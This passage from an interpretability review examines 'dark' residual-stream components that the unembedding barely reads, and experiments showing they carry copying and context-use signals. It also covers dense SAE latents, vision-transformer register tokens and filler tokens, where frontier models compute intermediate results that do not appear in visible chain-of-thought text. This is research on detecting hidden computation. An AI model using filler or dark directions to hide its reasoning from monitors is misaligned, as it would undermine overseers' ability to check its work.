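This signal also appears outside neurons, in the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary of directions. Most latents are active on few tokens, but some are active on more than 10%, and researchers suspected that these dense latents were flaws of the method. The team took a model's activations, removed the space spanned by the dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, which suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model.

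Some dense latents respond to the weakly read directions. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much of each latent's input weights lay along the ten weakest singular directions of W_U. Only 0.4% of latents scored above 0.2, but three quarters of these were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

One pair of these latents tracks confidence, with a combined activation that correlates strongly with the entropy of the output. The SAE needs two latents, pointing in opposite directions, to represent both ends of one line because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Removing the information along this line changed the entropy much more than doing the same for randomly chosen latents, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze the RMSNorm divisor. This is the mechanism Stolfo and colleagues found in neurons, here observed in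 a newer generation of model.

Other latents aligned with the weak directions hardly changed the entropy, and no one knows what they do. The tokens that activate them show no clear pattern. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues suggest that some may track attention sinks. But in the last layer, a sink signal would only be left over from earlier layers. These latents might also affect the choice between tokens with similar probabilities without changing entropy much. The evidence comes from one layer of one model and is too weak to show that the unexplained latents take part in hidden computation.

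### Separating lost information from changed confidence

Normalisation complicates any experiment that deletes dark components. In the worked example, deleting the dark component of length 4 raises the favourite token's probability from 86% to 95%. If the favourite is wrong, the NLL rises from 1.95 to 3.05, even though the deleted component contained no information about which token was right.

This distortion could be large in real models. Kuleshova and colleagues found that the dark component averaged 77% of a vector's length in Qwen3-8B. If a final vector had that share, deleting its dark component would multiply the logits from the visible component by about 1.57, which is 1/√(1 − 0.77²). For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the average was 58%, the factor would be 1.23. Deleting a random 5% of directions would multiply the logits by only about 1.03, so the usual random control does not reproduce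 the change in confidence. Some of the extra damage that Cancedda saw after removing the dark band in the final layers may therefore be overconfidence.

An intervention on dark components should therefore keep the vector's length fixed. When Kuleshova and colleagues swapped dark components between texts, they rescaled each altered vector to its original length, which keeps it in proportion to whatever later blocks add. But rescaling does not fully control for confidence, because RMSNorm divides out the overall length and confidence depends on how much of the vector is visible.

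Suppose a residual vector has a visible component of length 3 and a dark component of length 4, giving an overall length of 5. Replacing the dark component with one of length 8 increases the overall length to 8.54. Rescaling the new vector to length 5 shrinks the visible component to 1.76. Even though the overall length is unchanged from the original, the logits fall from 60% to 35% of what they would be with no dark component.

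It is better to shrink the replacement from length 8 to 4 before inserting it. The total length then stays at 5 and the visible component at 3, so the next normalisation scales the visible component exactly as before. Any change in the output must come from the dark component's direction, which could hold information about the text.

When researchers delete a component, they have no replacement to rescale. If they delete it after the last block, they can instead freeze the normalisation's divisor, as Stolfo and colleagues did. If they delete it earlier, they would also have to freeze the divisor in every later block. Measuring accuracy alongside NLL also helps, because shrinking all the final logits by the same factor cannot change which token the model ranks first.

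## Copying and context use carried by dark components

The length of a dark component conveys only one number per token, but its direction could encode much more, such as the token's identity, its neighbours or its place in the text. Later attention heads could use that information before W_U is applied. Kuleshova and colleagues tested whether models do this by disturbing dark components at every token except the first. This leaves the first token's sink intact, so the damage they found can't come from disrupting the attention sinks that Cancedda took to be the dark subspace's main purpose.

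### Copying a random sequence

The first test uses text that a model can't predict from anything it learned in training. Each of the 128 sequences consists of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model can only guess during the first half, but it gets nearly every token of the second half right by copying. The heads that do this are called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them as heads that, on repeated random tokens, attend to the token that followed the current token's last occurrence and make the model more likely to predict it next.

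Kuleshova and colleagues used Cancedda's method to swap dark components between these sequences at the same positions, then restored each vector's original length. They did this in windows of four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, copying almost disappeared for every window starting between layers 4 and 20, with accuracy falling by up to 95%. Accuracy fell less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

General damage doesn't seem to explain this. On four collections of ordinary text, the altered models' NLL stayed close to normal in most windows, and below that of a much smaller model from the same family. As a control, the researchers also swapped directions from the middle of W_U's spectrum. For each window, they chose the smallest middle band of at least 205 directions whose swap raised NLL on WikiText-2 as much as the dark swap did.

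In Qwen, the control left copying largely intact. In layers 16 to 19, the matching band contained 3,690 of the model's 4,096 directions, so replacing 90% of the directions harmed copying far less than replacing the darkest 5%. However, the band's size varies erratically, with 205 directions for layers 8 to 11 and 2,706 for layers 12 to 15, so the control is a very different intervention from one window to the next. The difference between the control and the dark swap is also less clear in Llama. In layers 24 to 27, the control raised the NLL of the repeated half more than the dark swap did, although the dark swap still reduced accuracy more.

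### Following a passage that contradicts stored knowledge

Two further tests, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, pair a question with a passage that supports a wrong answer. One NQ-Swap passage gives the lead role in *Crocodile Dundee* to Gyanendra of Nepal instead of Paul Hogan. Kuleshova and colleagues first recorded what each model answered without the passage. They counted the model as following the passage if it gave the passage's answer a lower average NLL than its original answer. For comparison, they used three sets of yes/no questions with no passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan.

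Because these prompts vary in length, the researchers shuffled the dark components among the tokens of each prompt instead of swapping them between prompts. They again left the first token alone and restored each vector's length. As before, they matched the control to the shuffle's effect on WikiText-2.

| Model and test | Untouched | Dark shuffled, layers 16–19 | Control, layers 16–19 | Dark shuffled, layers 20–23 | Control, layers 20–23 |
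|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 88% | 30% | 61% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 98% | 69% | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, stored facts | 95–100% | 92–99% | 55–63% | 93–99% | 80–83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 83% | 54% | 88% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictQA | 96% | 89% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stored facts | 95–100% | 93–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 95–100% |

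When the dark components in layers 20 to 23 are shuffled, Qwen follows the passage in only 22% of NQ-Swap cases but still recalls stored facts almost as well as before. A model that ignored the passage would score close to zero rather than 50%, because the alternative is the answer it gives without the passage. Shuffling may affect ConflictQA less because its passages repeat the false answer. The ConflictQA passage that Kuleshova and colleagues print names the false author four times, while their NQ-Swap passage names Gyanendra once.

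Llama drops from 83% to 54% in layers 16 to 19, while the control rises slightly. The drop looks mild in layers 20 to 23, the window the paper features. The effect in Llama is therefore real, but it peaks earlier than in Qwen.

The Qwen control is weaker evidence than its 81% suggests, because in layers 16 to 19 it cut the factual scores to between 55% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Matching the control to the dark shuffle by average NLL on Wikipedia text rules out the simplest explanation, that the dark shuffle is more destructive overall. But two interventions that raise average NLL equally can still damage a particular ability very differently.

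When the researchers shuffled only the darkest 32, 64 or 128 directions in layers 20 to 23, Qwen followed the NQ-Swap passage in 76%, 63% and 37% of cases, respectively. The two nearly unread directions Xu found in Qwen3-8B are therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect. If they are among the darkest 32 here, they can account for only a small part of it.

Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a distractor, a plausible name found neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. When they shuffled the dark components, the passage's answer became less likely, while the stored answer and the distractor became more likely by almost the same amount. Qwen had therefore lost access to the passage and shifted toward plausible names in general, rather than switching to the answer in its memory.

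### Strengthening and weakening the dark component

If dark components help a model use its context, making them larger might make it follow the passage more often. The researchers tested this in layers 20 to 23 with

ĥ = (1 + α)h_dark + (1 − α)h_visible

and then restored the vector's length. To weaken the dark component, they swapped the signs. Strengthening it made both models follow the passage more often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In Llama the gain peaked at about α = 0.2 and then declined.

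The intervention is stronger than it looks from the value of α. At α = 0.2, the ratio of dark to visible length rises by a factor of 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, so a dark component with 60% of the vector's length would end up with 75%. The researchers did this at four consecutive layers, so if the blocks in between changed nothing, the ratio would end up at about five times its original value. Llama's decline at higher settings could then easily come from vectors unlike any that occurred in its training, as Kuleshova and colleagues suggest.

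This experiment is weaker evidence than the swaps. Strengthening the dark component also shrinks the visible one, so the model could be following the passage because the stored answer has become harder to retrieve. The control doesn't settle this. In Qwen, it scales a middle band of only 205 directions, which probably holds little of the vector, so the almost flat result is unsurprising. In Llama, whose middle band has 883 directions, strengthening the band lowers context use and weakening it raises context use, the opposite of what happens with the dark component. The researchers point out that scaling the middle band also changes the relative weight of the dark directions, which would produce this pattern.

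### The Dark Matter Ratio and a hallucination detector

The scaling results suggested that the size of the dark component might reveal how much a model is using its context. Kuleshova and colleagues define the Dark Matter Ratio (DMR) as the dark component's share of the vector's total length:

DMR = ‖P_dark h‖ / ‖h‖ = r/√(1 + r²)

where r is Cancedda's U-dark ratio. A U-dark ratio of 0.75 is therefore a DMR of 0.60.

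Their detector, DarkLens, looks for unfaithful responses, meaning ones that contradict the source text or go beyond it. It gives each generated token a score:

score = α · (sum of PKS over chosen layers) − β · DMR

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) comes from an earlier detector, ReDeEP. PKS measures how much the logit lens prediction changes across a feed-forward block, on the assumption that a large change means the block has supplied stored knowledge. DarkLens takes the DMR at a single layer and averages the token scores over the response. A high score means strong reliance on stored knowledge and weak use of the context.

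The table gives the range of AUROC across models. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random unfaithful response above a random faithful one, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Task | DarkLens | ReDeEP | MaxProb, a confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from MS MARCO passages, 3 models | 0.71–0.77 | 0.63–0.72 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Summarising CNN/Daily Mail articles, 3 models | 0.58–0.66 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.51–0.61 |
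| One-sentence summaries from XSum, 6 models | 0.65–0.71 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.54–0.63 |

DarkLens usually scores best of the thirteen methods compared, but the margins are often within the 0.02 to 0.07 by which its own scores vary between data splits. It needs no attention maps, extra runs or trained probe. Most of its performance comes from the DMR, which scores 0.72 to 0.77 alone on MS MARCO, where adding PKS doesn't improve the result. Replacing the dark directions with 64 from the middle of the spectrum cuts the DMR's score to between 0.50 and 0.57 in the four cases tested, so an arbitrary low-dimensional projection is not enough.

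None of this shows what the dark component contains. The DMR also falls when the visible component grows, which might happen when a model settles early on a likely next word without using the source. And a larger dark component doesn't always go with more context use. *Context Copying Modulation* examined last-layer entropy neurons, which write mostly into weakly read directions, on prompts that state a falsehood and then have the model complete it. Disabling twelve of these neurons in Phi-1.5 made the model copy slightly more. When the model had originally given neither its stored answer nor the one stated in the prompt, it switched to copying on 2.5% of prompts, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were disabled. When it had originally given its stored answer, it switched on only 0.4%. Some dark output in the last layer therefore slightly suppresses copying, although dark components in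 the middle layers support it.

### Stored content or signals for finding it

The swaps show that later blocks use dark components, but not what they use them for. A dark component could hold the content that a head copies, such as the identity of the word "Gyanendra". It could instead hold an address, a signal that helps attention find the right token, while the content lies in the visible part. The difference matters in a search for hidden computation because an address reveals much less than the content does about what a model is working on.

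Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that dark directions carry signals that steer attention heads, but leave the mechanism open. Their two experiments disturb different things, which narrows the possibilities:

| Information in the dark component | Swap between random sequences | Shuffle within one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | Kept | Scrambled |
| Properties shared by the whole text, such as topic | Replaced | Mostly kept |
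| Information about the particular token | Replaced | Scrambled |

Position can't explain the copying result, because the swap preserves position. Topic can't explain the NQ-Swap result either. Only information specific to each token is lost in both experiments.

That information could still determine where the model copies from rather than what it copies. Suppose one sequence contains "vex lamp" twice and the donor contains "oak ruby" at the same positions. An early head marks the first "lamp" as the token that followed "vex". When "vex" appears again, an induction head uses that mark to find "lamp" and copies it. If the mark lies in the dark subspace, the swap replaces it with a mark for "oak", and the induction head finds no match for "vex". If the identity of "lamp" lies there instead, the head finds the right position but copies "ruby". Accuracy falls in both cases, but counting how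 often the model outputs "ruby" would help distinguish them.

Other work makes the address interpretation more plausible. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, found that many induction heads share a small "bridge" subspace through which earlier heads pass them these marks. Outside GPT-2, they gave the bridge a twentieth of the model's dimensions, the same number as the dark subspace. Copying accuracy fell sharply when they removed the bridge from the attention calculation in a quarter of all heads, but only slightly when those heads could use nothing else. They changed how heads match tokens, not what heads copy, so losing the address is enough to disrupt copying. It is unknown whether the bridge overlaps with the dark subspace.

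*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports the same uneven damage from a different intervention, which disrupted the matching between tokens by replacing the largest values in the queries and keys with an average value. Llama 3 8B's accuracy at finding a short code hidden in meaningless text fell from 100% to 9% or less. Its accuracy on questions about cities, the same test that Kuleshova's team later used, fell only from 99% to 88%. Damaged matching would therefore produce a selective loss of context use. Lost content would produce the same pattern, because the factual questions have no passage to retrieve anything from.

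Models also use more than one kind of signal to find an item in their context. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. By moving internal states between prompts, they separated three signals: the position of the relevant clause in the list, the word bound to the answer, and a direct pointer to the answer. In a list of twenty clauses, position worked well near the start and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, and the models relied more on the other two signals.

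Shuffling dark components could scramble any of these signals, so the NQ-Swap result may partly reflect lost position information. The control supports this concern, because shuffling the middle band also reduced context use in early layers, sometimes more than the dark shuffle did in Llama. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that, in one layer of the model it examined, position, longer-range context and the output of copying mostly occupy separate subspaces of 32 to 64 dimensions. Shuffling 205 directions could disturb parts of all of them.

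A third possibility is that dark components control whether the model answers from context or from memory. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that does this at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Setting the residual stream's value along this direction to 6 or −6 made a fine-tuned version of the model answer from the passage or from memory, and the model answered correctly in both modes for 83% of questions. Layer 16 is among the layers where shuffling dark components hurt Llama's context use most, but no one has checked whether the direction is dark.

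The switch reading fits the other results poorly. Random sequences have no remembered answer to switch to, yet the dark swap still stopped Qwen from copying them. A switch to memory should also have helped the stored answer more than the distractor. The address reading fits best so far, though it rests mostly on experiments that did not measure darkness.

### Why Qwen and Llama react differently

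One likely reason is that Qwen has a larger dark component. If the old and new dark components were unrelated, a swapped vector would have a cosine similarity to the original of 1 − DMR². The last-layer shares of 77% for Qwen and 58% for Llama give similarities of about 0.41 and 0.66, so the same procedure would disturb Qwen much more. But these shares come from the last layer, and the relevant swaps took place in earlier layers.

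Differences in how the models represent position explain less. Both use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys so that the position encoding itself depends only on the distance between two tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that absolute position still affects attention, partly through the residual stream. They attribute about 62% of this effect to the residual stream in Llama-3.2-3B but only 21% in Qwen-2.5-3B. If scrambled positions caused the NQ-Swap result, Llama's performance should probably have dropped more than Qwen's, but it dropped less. The effect of absolute position was also concentrated in the first 25 tokens, so it would matter little in most of a long passage. However, Kuleshova's team studied larger related models, which may differ.

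The identity of the first token may also matter. Ruscio and colleagues found that attention heads in Qwen pass this identity on to later tokens, whereas Llama's first token is always BOS. Swapping dark components between sequences in Qwen might therefore mix signals about two different first tokens. This could not explain the NQ-Swap result, because all the components there come from the same prompt.

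### Directions that change slowly through a text

Cancedda's original guess about long-range information would require dark directions that change slowly from one token to the next. Gemma-2-2B appears to have some slowly changing directions. In preliminary measurements on 5,000 web documents, about 31 directions in layer 12 accounted for most of the unusually long-lasting signals. Along a typical direction in their span, the signal persists for about 25 tokens, compared with one token for a random direction. Shuffling the words of each document destroys the persistence, so it depends on word order and not just on which words a document contains. The directions mostly seem to track the kind of document, such as its formatting, subject area or level of formality.

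No one has measured whether these directions are dark. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so its dark subspace would have 115 dimensions. About 5% of the slow subspace, or roughly one and a half of its 31 dimensions, would lie inside the dark subspace by chance. Only a clearly larger overlap would support Cancedda's guess. Even a larger overlap would need a further check, because the slow signals depend on directions along which activations vary a lot, and Xu found that dark directions hold a disproportionate share of the variance in other models.

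Slow directions could not explain the copying results. A random sequence has no topic or format to track, and shuffling dark components within a prompt leaves a slowly changing signal nearly intact. If dark directions also hold long-lived information about a text, they hold it in addition to the token-specific information that copying needs.

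## Register and filler tokens: storage and computation at idle positions

A dark direction is spare capacity within one token's vector. Whole tokens can also be spare, when their own content matters so little that the model can use their vectors for something else. Photographs contain many such tokens because, for example, patches of blue sky look much alike. Text contains fewer, but a user can add them by typing a row of dots before the answer.

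### Background patches that describe the whole image

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It adds a class token, whose final vector summarises the image. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so every patch can read from the whole image and from the class token.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. About 2% of patches in its largest version had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm patches mostly lay in uniform background, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. They stood out from about layer 15 of 40. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training.

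Darcet and colleagues tested what these vectors contain by training probes, simple linear models that predict something from a single token's vector. One probe predicted the patch's position in the image and another reconstructed its pixels, which tested for local information. Others tested for global information by predicting what the whole image showed from one randomly chosen patch's vector.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
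|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Image category, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The gap is small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft and cars. A patch of empty sky can't show the type of aircraft, so that information must have come from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content, and store and process global information in its place.

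The fix was to give the model register tokens, extra tokens that start from a learned vector and that the model discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the registers had high norms instead. In a model with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft types with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same model without registers. Four registers added less than 2% to the computation. On one dataset, they raised the share of images in which an object-finding method correctly located an object from 35.3% to 55.4%.

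A successful probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) tested for such use in DINOv2 models by letting the class token read only the patches or only the registers in the last attention layer. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the normal output. In the largest, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches alone did, so that model relies on what its registers contain.

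### The neurons that create high-norm patches

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the long vectors to a few neurons. In a small version of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward block fired strongly at the high-norm patches. The team called them register neurons. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set that neuron to zero at every other patch, the long vector moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange several long vectors in the shape of a heart.

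The same method can move the long vectors out of the image. Jiang and colleagues appended an all-zero token and activated the register neurons there, which gave the model a register without retraining. In the large version of DINOv2, a probe on this test-time register reached 84.5% on ImageNet. This matched the result for the original high-norm patches, compared with 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image.

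Switching the register neurons off instead of moving their activity cut OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. This suggests the model needs the long vectors, but not necessarily as storage. Jiang and colleagues also report that a bias in the attention calculation can replace them. If that bias is the same for every image, it stores nothing about the image, and the drop in accuracy may come from losing an attention sink.

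Darcet and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's high-norm patches stood out in maps of the keys and queries but not in maps of the values, which also points towards a sink. The value matrix seems to filter out whatever makes these vectors long, so heads can attend to the patches without copying that part. This evidence comes from inspecting maps by eye, and it doesn't rule out that heads copy other information from the same patches.

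### Where the storage account holds

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the probes on more models. It counted the longest 2% of vectors in each model as high-norm, whether or not they formed a distinct group. The table gives ImageNet accuracy from a single patch.

| Model | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest version | 50.0% | 68.3% |
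| OpenCLIP, base version | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium version | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small version | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small version | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVTv2, b2 version | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The storage account holds for the first three models. Two have fewer than 300 million parameters, so the effect is not limited to large models. The small DINOv2 has no distinct group of high-norm vectors, and the 2% with the highest norms hold hardly any extra global information. Swin and PVTv2 are hierarchical models, which merge patches into coarser ones. In PVTv2, the high-norm patches were worse for classification, but a probe could identify their position every time. It would get this result if the high-norm patches always occurred in the same place.

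The loss of local information also varies between models. In the largest DINOv2, the accuracy of predicting a patch's position was 45.5% for ordinary patches and 7.6% for high-norm ones. In OpenCLIP and DeiT3 it was between 7% and 8% for both kinds, so even ordinary patches held little position information. Pixels were harder to reconstruct from high-norm patches than from ordinary ones in every model except Swin.

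Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches in the large DINOv2 that received a lot of attention without having unusually long vectors. So in vision models, as in language models, long vectors and high attention don't always occur together.

Registers may also hold little information that isn't elsewhere in the model. When Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a classifier on the class token and the average patch, adding the registers to its input slightly lowered its accuracy for the small and base DINOv2 models and raised it by only 0.1 points for the large one.

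### How global information reaches the patches

A likely reason for this overlap is that the patches copy from the class token. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) followed background patches through the 24 blocks of the large DINOv2. The patches that later became abnormal first attended unusually strongly to the class token, peaking at 40% in block 15. Their vectors began to lengthen sharply around block 17, and the class token began to attend heavily to them around blocks 18 to 20.

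A simplified calculation shows how repeated copying makes a patch resemble the class token. Suppose every patch gives the class token at least a share ε of its attention in each layer, and the class token keeps pointing in the same direction. Let ρ be the largest distance between any patch's vector and the class token's, divided by the length of the latter. Ma and colleagues prove that

ρ_next ≤ (1 − ε/2)ρ

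With ε = 0.4, ρ shrinks by at least a fifth per layer, so at most 11% of it is left after ten layers. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward blocks and treats all patches alike, so it can't explain why only a few patches become abnormal or why their vectors grow so long.

To test whether the copying causes the long vectors, Ma and colleagues capped how much attention any patch could give the class token.

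| Cap on attention to the class token | Length of high-norm patches | Length of other background patches | Class token's attention to high-norm patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 29% |
| 30% | 354 | 53 | 25% |
| 20% | 289 | 52 | 22% |
| 10% | 173 | 50 | 14% |
| 0% | 124 | 49 | 12% |

Completely blocking the route for copying from the class token shortened the high-norm vectors by 76% without adding any registers. They were still two and a half times as long as other background vectors, so this copying is a major cause of their length but not the only one.

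Blocking the route made the largest DINOv2 better at finding objects, raising the share it located correctly from 52.4% to 62.1% on one dataset. Performance should have dropped if the model needed these patches as working memory. However, finding objects relies on accurate local information, so the test could miss a loss of global information. Ma and colleagues also altered only pretrained models. A model trained from the start with this route blocked might learn to store global information elsewhere.

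### Adding idle tokens to a language model

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between a question and its answer. The model processes each one through every layer and can use the results when it produces the answer. The visible text contains no reasoning, so any useful computation at these positions is hidden.

In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). Pfau and colleagues then showed that transformers can learn to use filler. They trained a small Llama-style model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit groups, and the model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example,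 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero.

Twelve groups form 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. Each dot can add one pair in one layer and look for a matching third group in the next. The answer token then checks whether any dot found a match. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them on the longer problems, even with five times as many training steps. On a second task, which encoded the input and revealed the code only at the end, it reached 94%.

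The model learned this only with special training. Pfau and colleagues mixed the dot sequences with written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, so that the model could compute each step at a separate dot. The model did not learn to use dots from written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

Other researchers trained models with dedicated extra tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes pause tokens, which give a model more computation before it answers, and gist tokens, which compress a long text into a few reusable vectors. Goyal and colleagues found that pause tokens helped on a range of benchmarks when the model had them from the start of pretraining. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) note in *Reading Between the Dots* that the results were mixed when pause tokens were introduced only in fine-tuning.

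### More work in parallel, but no longer chains of steps

Filler tokens, such as dots, add positions but not layers. At layer 10, a dot can use only what it and earlier tokens computed by the end of layer 9, so a result that depends on another must be computed at least one layer later. A 60-layer model can do a thousand calculations in parallel across a thousand dots, but no chain of attention steps can be longer than 60. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model feeds each token it generates back in at the first layer.

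Extra positions still increase what a model can compute. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves this for narrow transformers with a fixed number of layers. It also reports that two-layer models could learn to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones when given pause tokens, but apparently not without them.

### Filler in frontier models

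Recent large models benefit from filler without any special training. Brauer and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with discovering this in commercial models. In one of Greenblatt's tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested thirteen models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The table gives selected results from both teams.

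| Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Recall a number and add another to it | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Recall two numbers and add them | 21% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 | Recall two numbers and add them | 27% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | Solve a chain of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Five to seven nested arithmetic operations | 46% | 57% |
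| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiply four-digit numbers | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | Multiply four-digit numbers | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | Multiply four-digit numbers | 70% | 69% |

Filler can help with a chain of equations because the chain is short enough to fit within the model's layers. GPT-5.5 was already so accurate on both of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks that filler could barely improve its results. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less reliable because the researchers couldn't place the filler in that model's reply themselves.

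The effect depends on the filler as well as the model. In DeepSeek V3, dots, numbers and letters all helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Baherwani and colleagues compared seventeen kinds of filler in Qwen3-235B on multiplication. The kinds that did the most harm without worked examples in the prompt gave the best results with five or ten examples. In a larger Qwen model, lists of words cut accuracy almost to zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Filler can therefore change how a model responds without helping it compute.

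Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler tokens, with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. Neither method gave the model a benefit from filler that lasted at test time, though reinforcement learning gave it strong preferences for certain kinds of filler.

### What the filler positions contain

Better scores alone don't prove that a model works on the question at the filler positions. For more direct evidence, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream at each filler dot while DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

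To test whether the model uses these values, they paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died. They then replaced the keys and values at the dots of one question with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model could still read the original question directly, which may be why it rarely gave the other question's answer.

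The transplant also worked with only part of the filler. On the task with two recalled numbers, transplanting all the dots moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens could most often read the first number moved it up by 65 places, while transplanting only the other 41 moved it up by 12.

Filler can improve answers without doing any work on the question. Brauer and colleagues got no benefit from placing filler before the question, as expected if the filler has to attend to it. But in one case, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler improved multiplication in Qwen3-235B even when they stopped it from attending to anything before it, so the filler vectors could not have contained anything about the question. They suggest that the filler redistributed attention or changed the positions of later tokens. If it redistributed attention,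 it would be acting more like an attention sink than like working memory.

### How these positions differ from attention sinks

High-norm patches resemble the BOS token in Llama 2, whose high-norm vector is the same in every prompt. Lappe and Giese compared the highest-norm register vector in the largest DINOv2 across different images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. An earlier team had found similar values for high-norm patches and concluded that these patches hold nothing specific to the image, which would contradict the probe results.

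Lappe and Giese resolved the contradiction by showing that a few huge coordinates dominate the similarity, as rogue dimensions do. If the part that varies between images is unrelated from one image to the next, it makes up about 0.11% of the squared length at a similarity of 0.9989. The learned gains in the normalisation before the next attention layer then shrink the huge coordinates relative to the others. If they made the huge coordinates 50 times smaller in relative terms, the varying part would grow to about 73% of the squared length. A vector can therefore look constant across images while the next layer reads different information from it for each one.

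This matters for language models too, because a sink may store information even if its residual vector is nearly constant. Unlike BOS, a sink in the middle of a text has earlier text to store. The normalised vectors that attention heads read are a better guide to what these later sinks store than the raw residual vectors.

Filler positions in DeepSeek V3 also differ from sinks in that they can hold a specific answer. Transplanting their contents from one question to another moves the answer too, which would not happen if they were empty sinks. A row of dots might have acted only as sinks, since full stops often carry massive activations in Llama and Qwen models.

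| Position | Vector length | What it contains | Is the content dark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token in Llama 2 | Very long | The same vector in every prompt | Mostly, as Cancedda measured |
| High-norm patches and registers in DINOv2 | Very long | Information about the image, beside a large constant part | Undefined, because the model has no unembedding |
| Filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 | Not reported | Intermediate results for the question | At least partly visible; dark share not measured |

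None of these experiments shows that models store information in the dark subspace at registers or filler tokens. DINOv2 produces image features instead of token scores, so it has no W_U to define a dark subspace. In OpenCLIP, the large component seems to lie in directions that the value matrix doesn't read, which is a different property. The logit lens can find many of the intermediate results at filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues ranked the lens's top tokens across all the filler positions, without using the correct values. The intermediate results were among the top two in 35 to 85% of the questions that the model answered correctly, depending on the model and task. They acknowledge that this method cannot detect anything stored in directions the unembedding doesn't read, so the same positions could also hold dark content.

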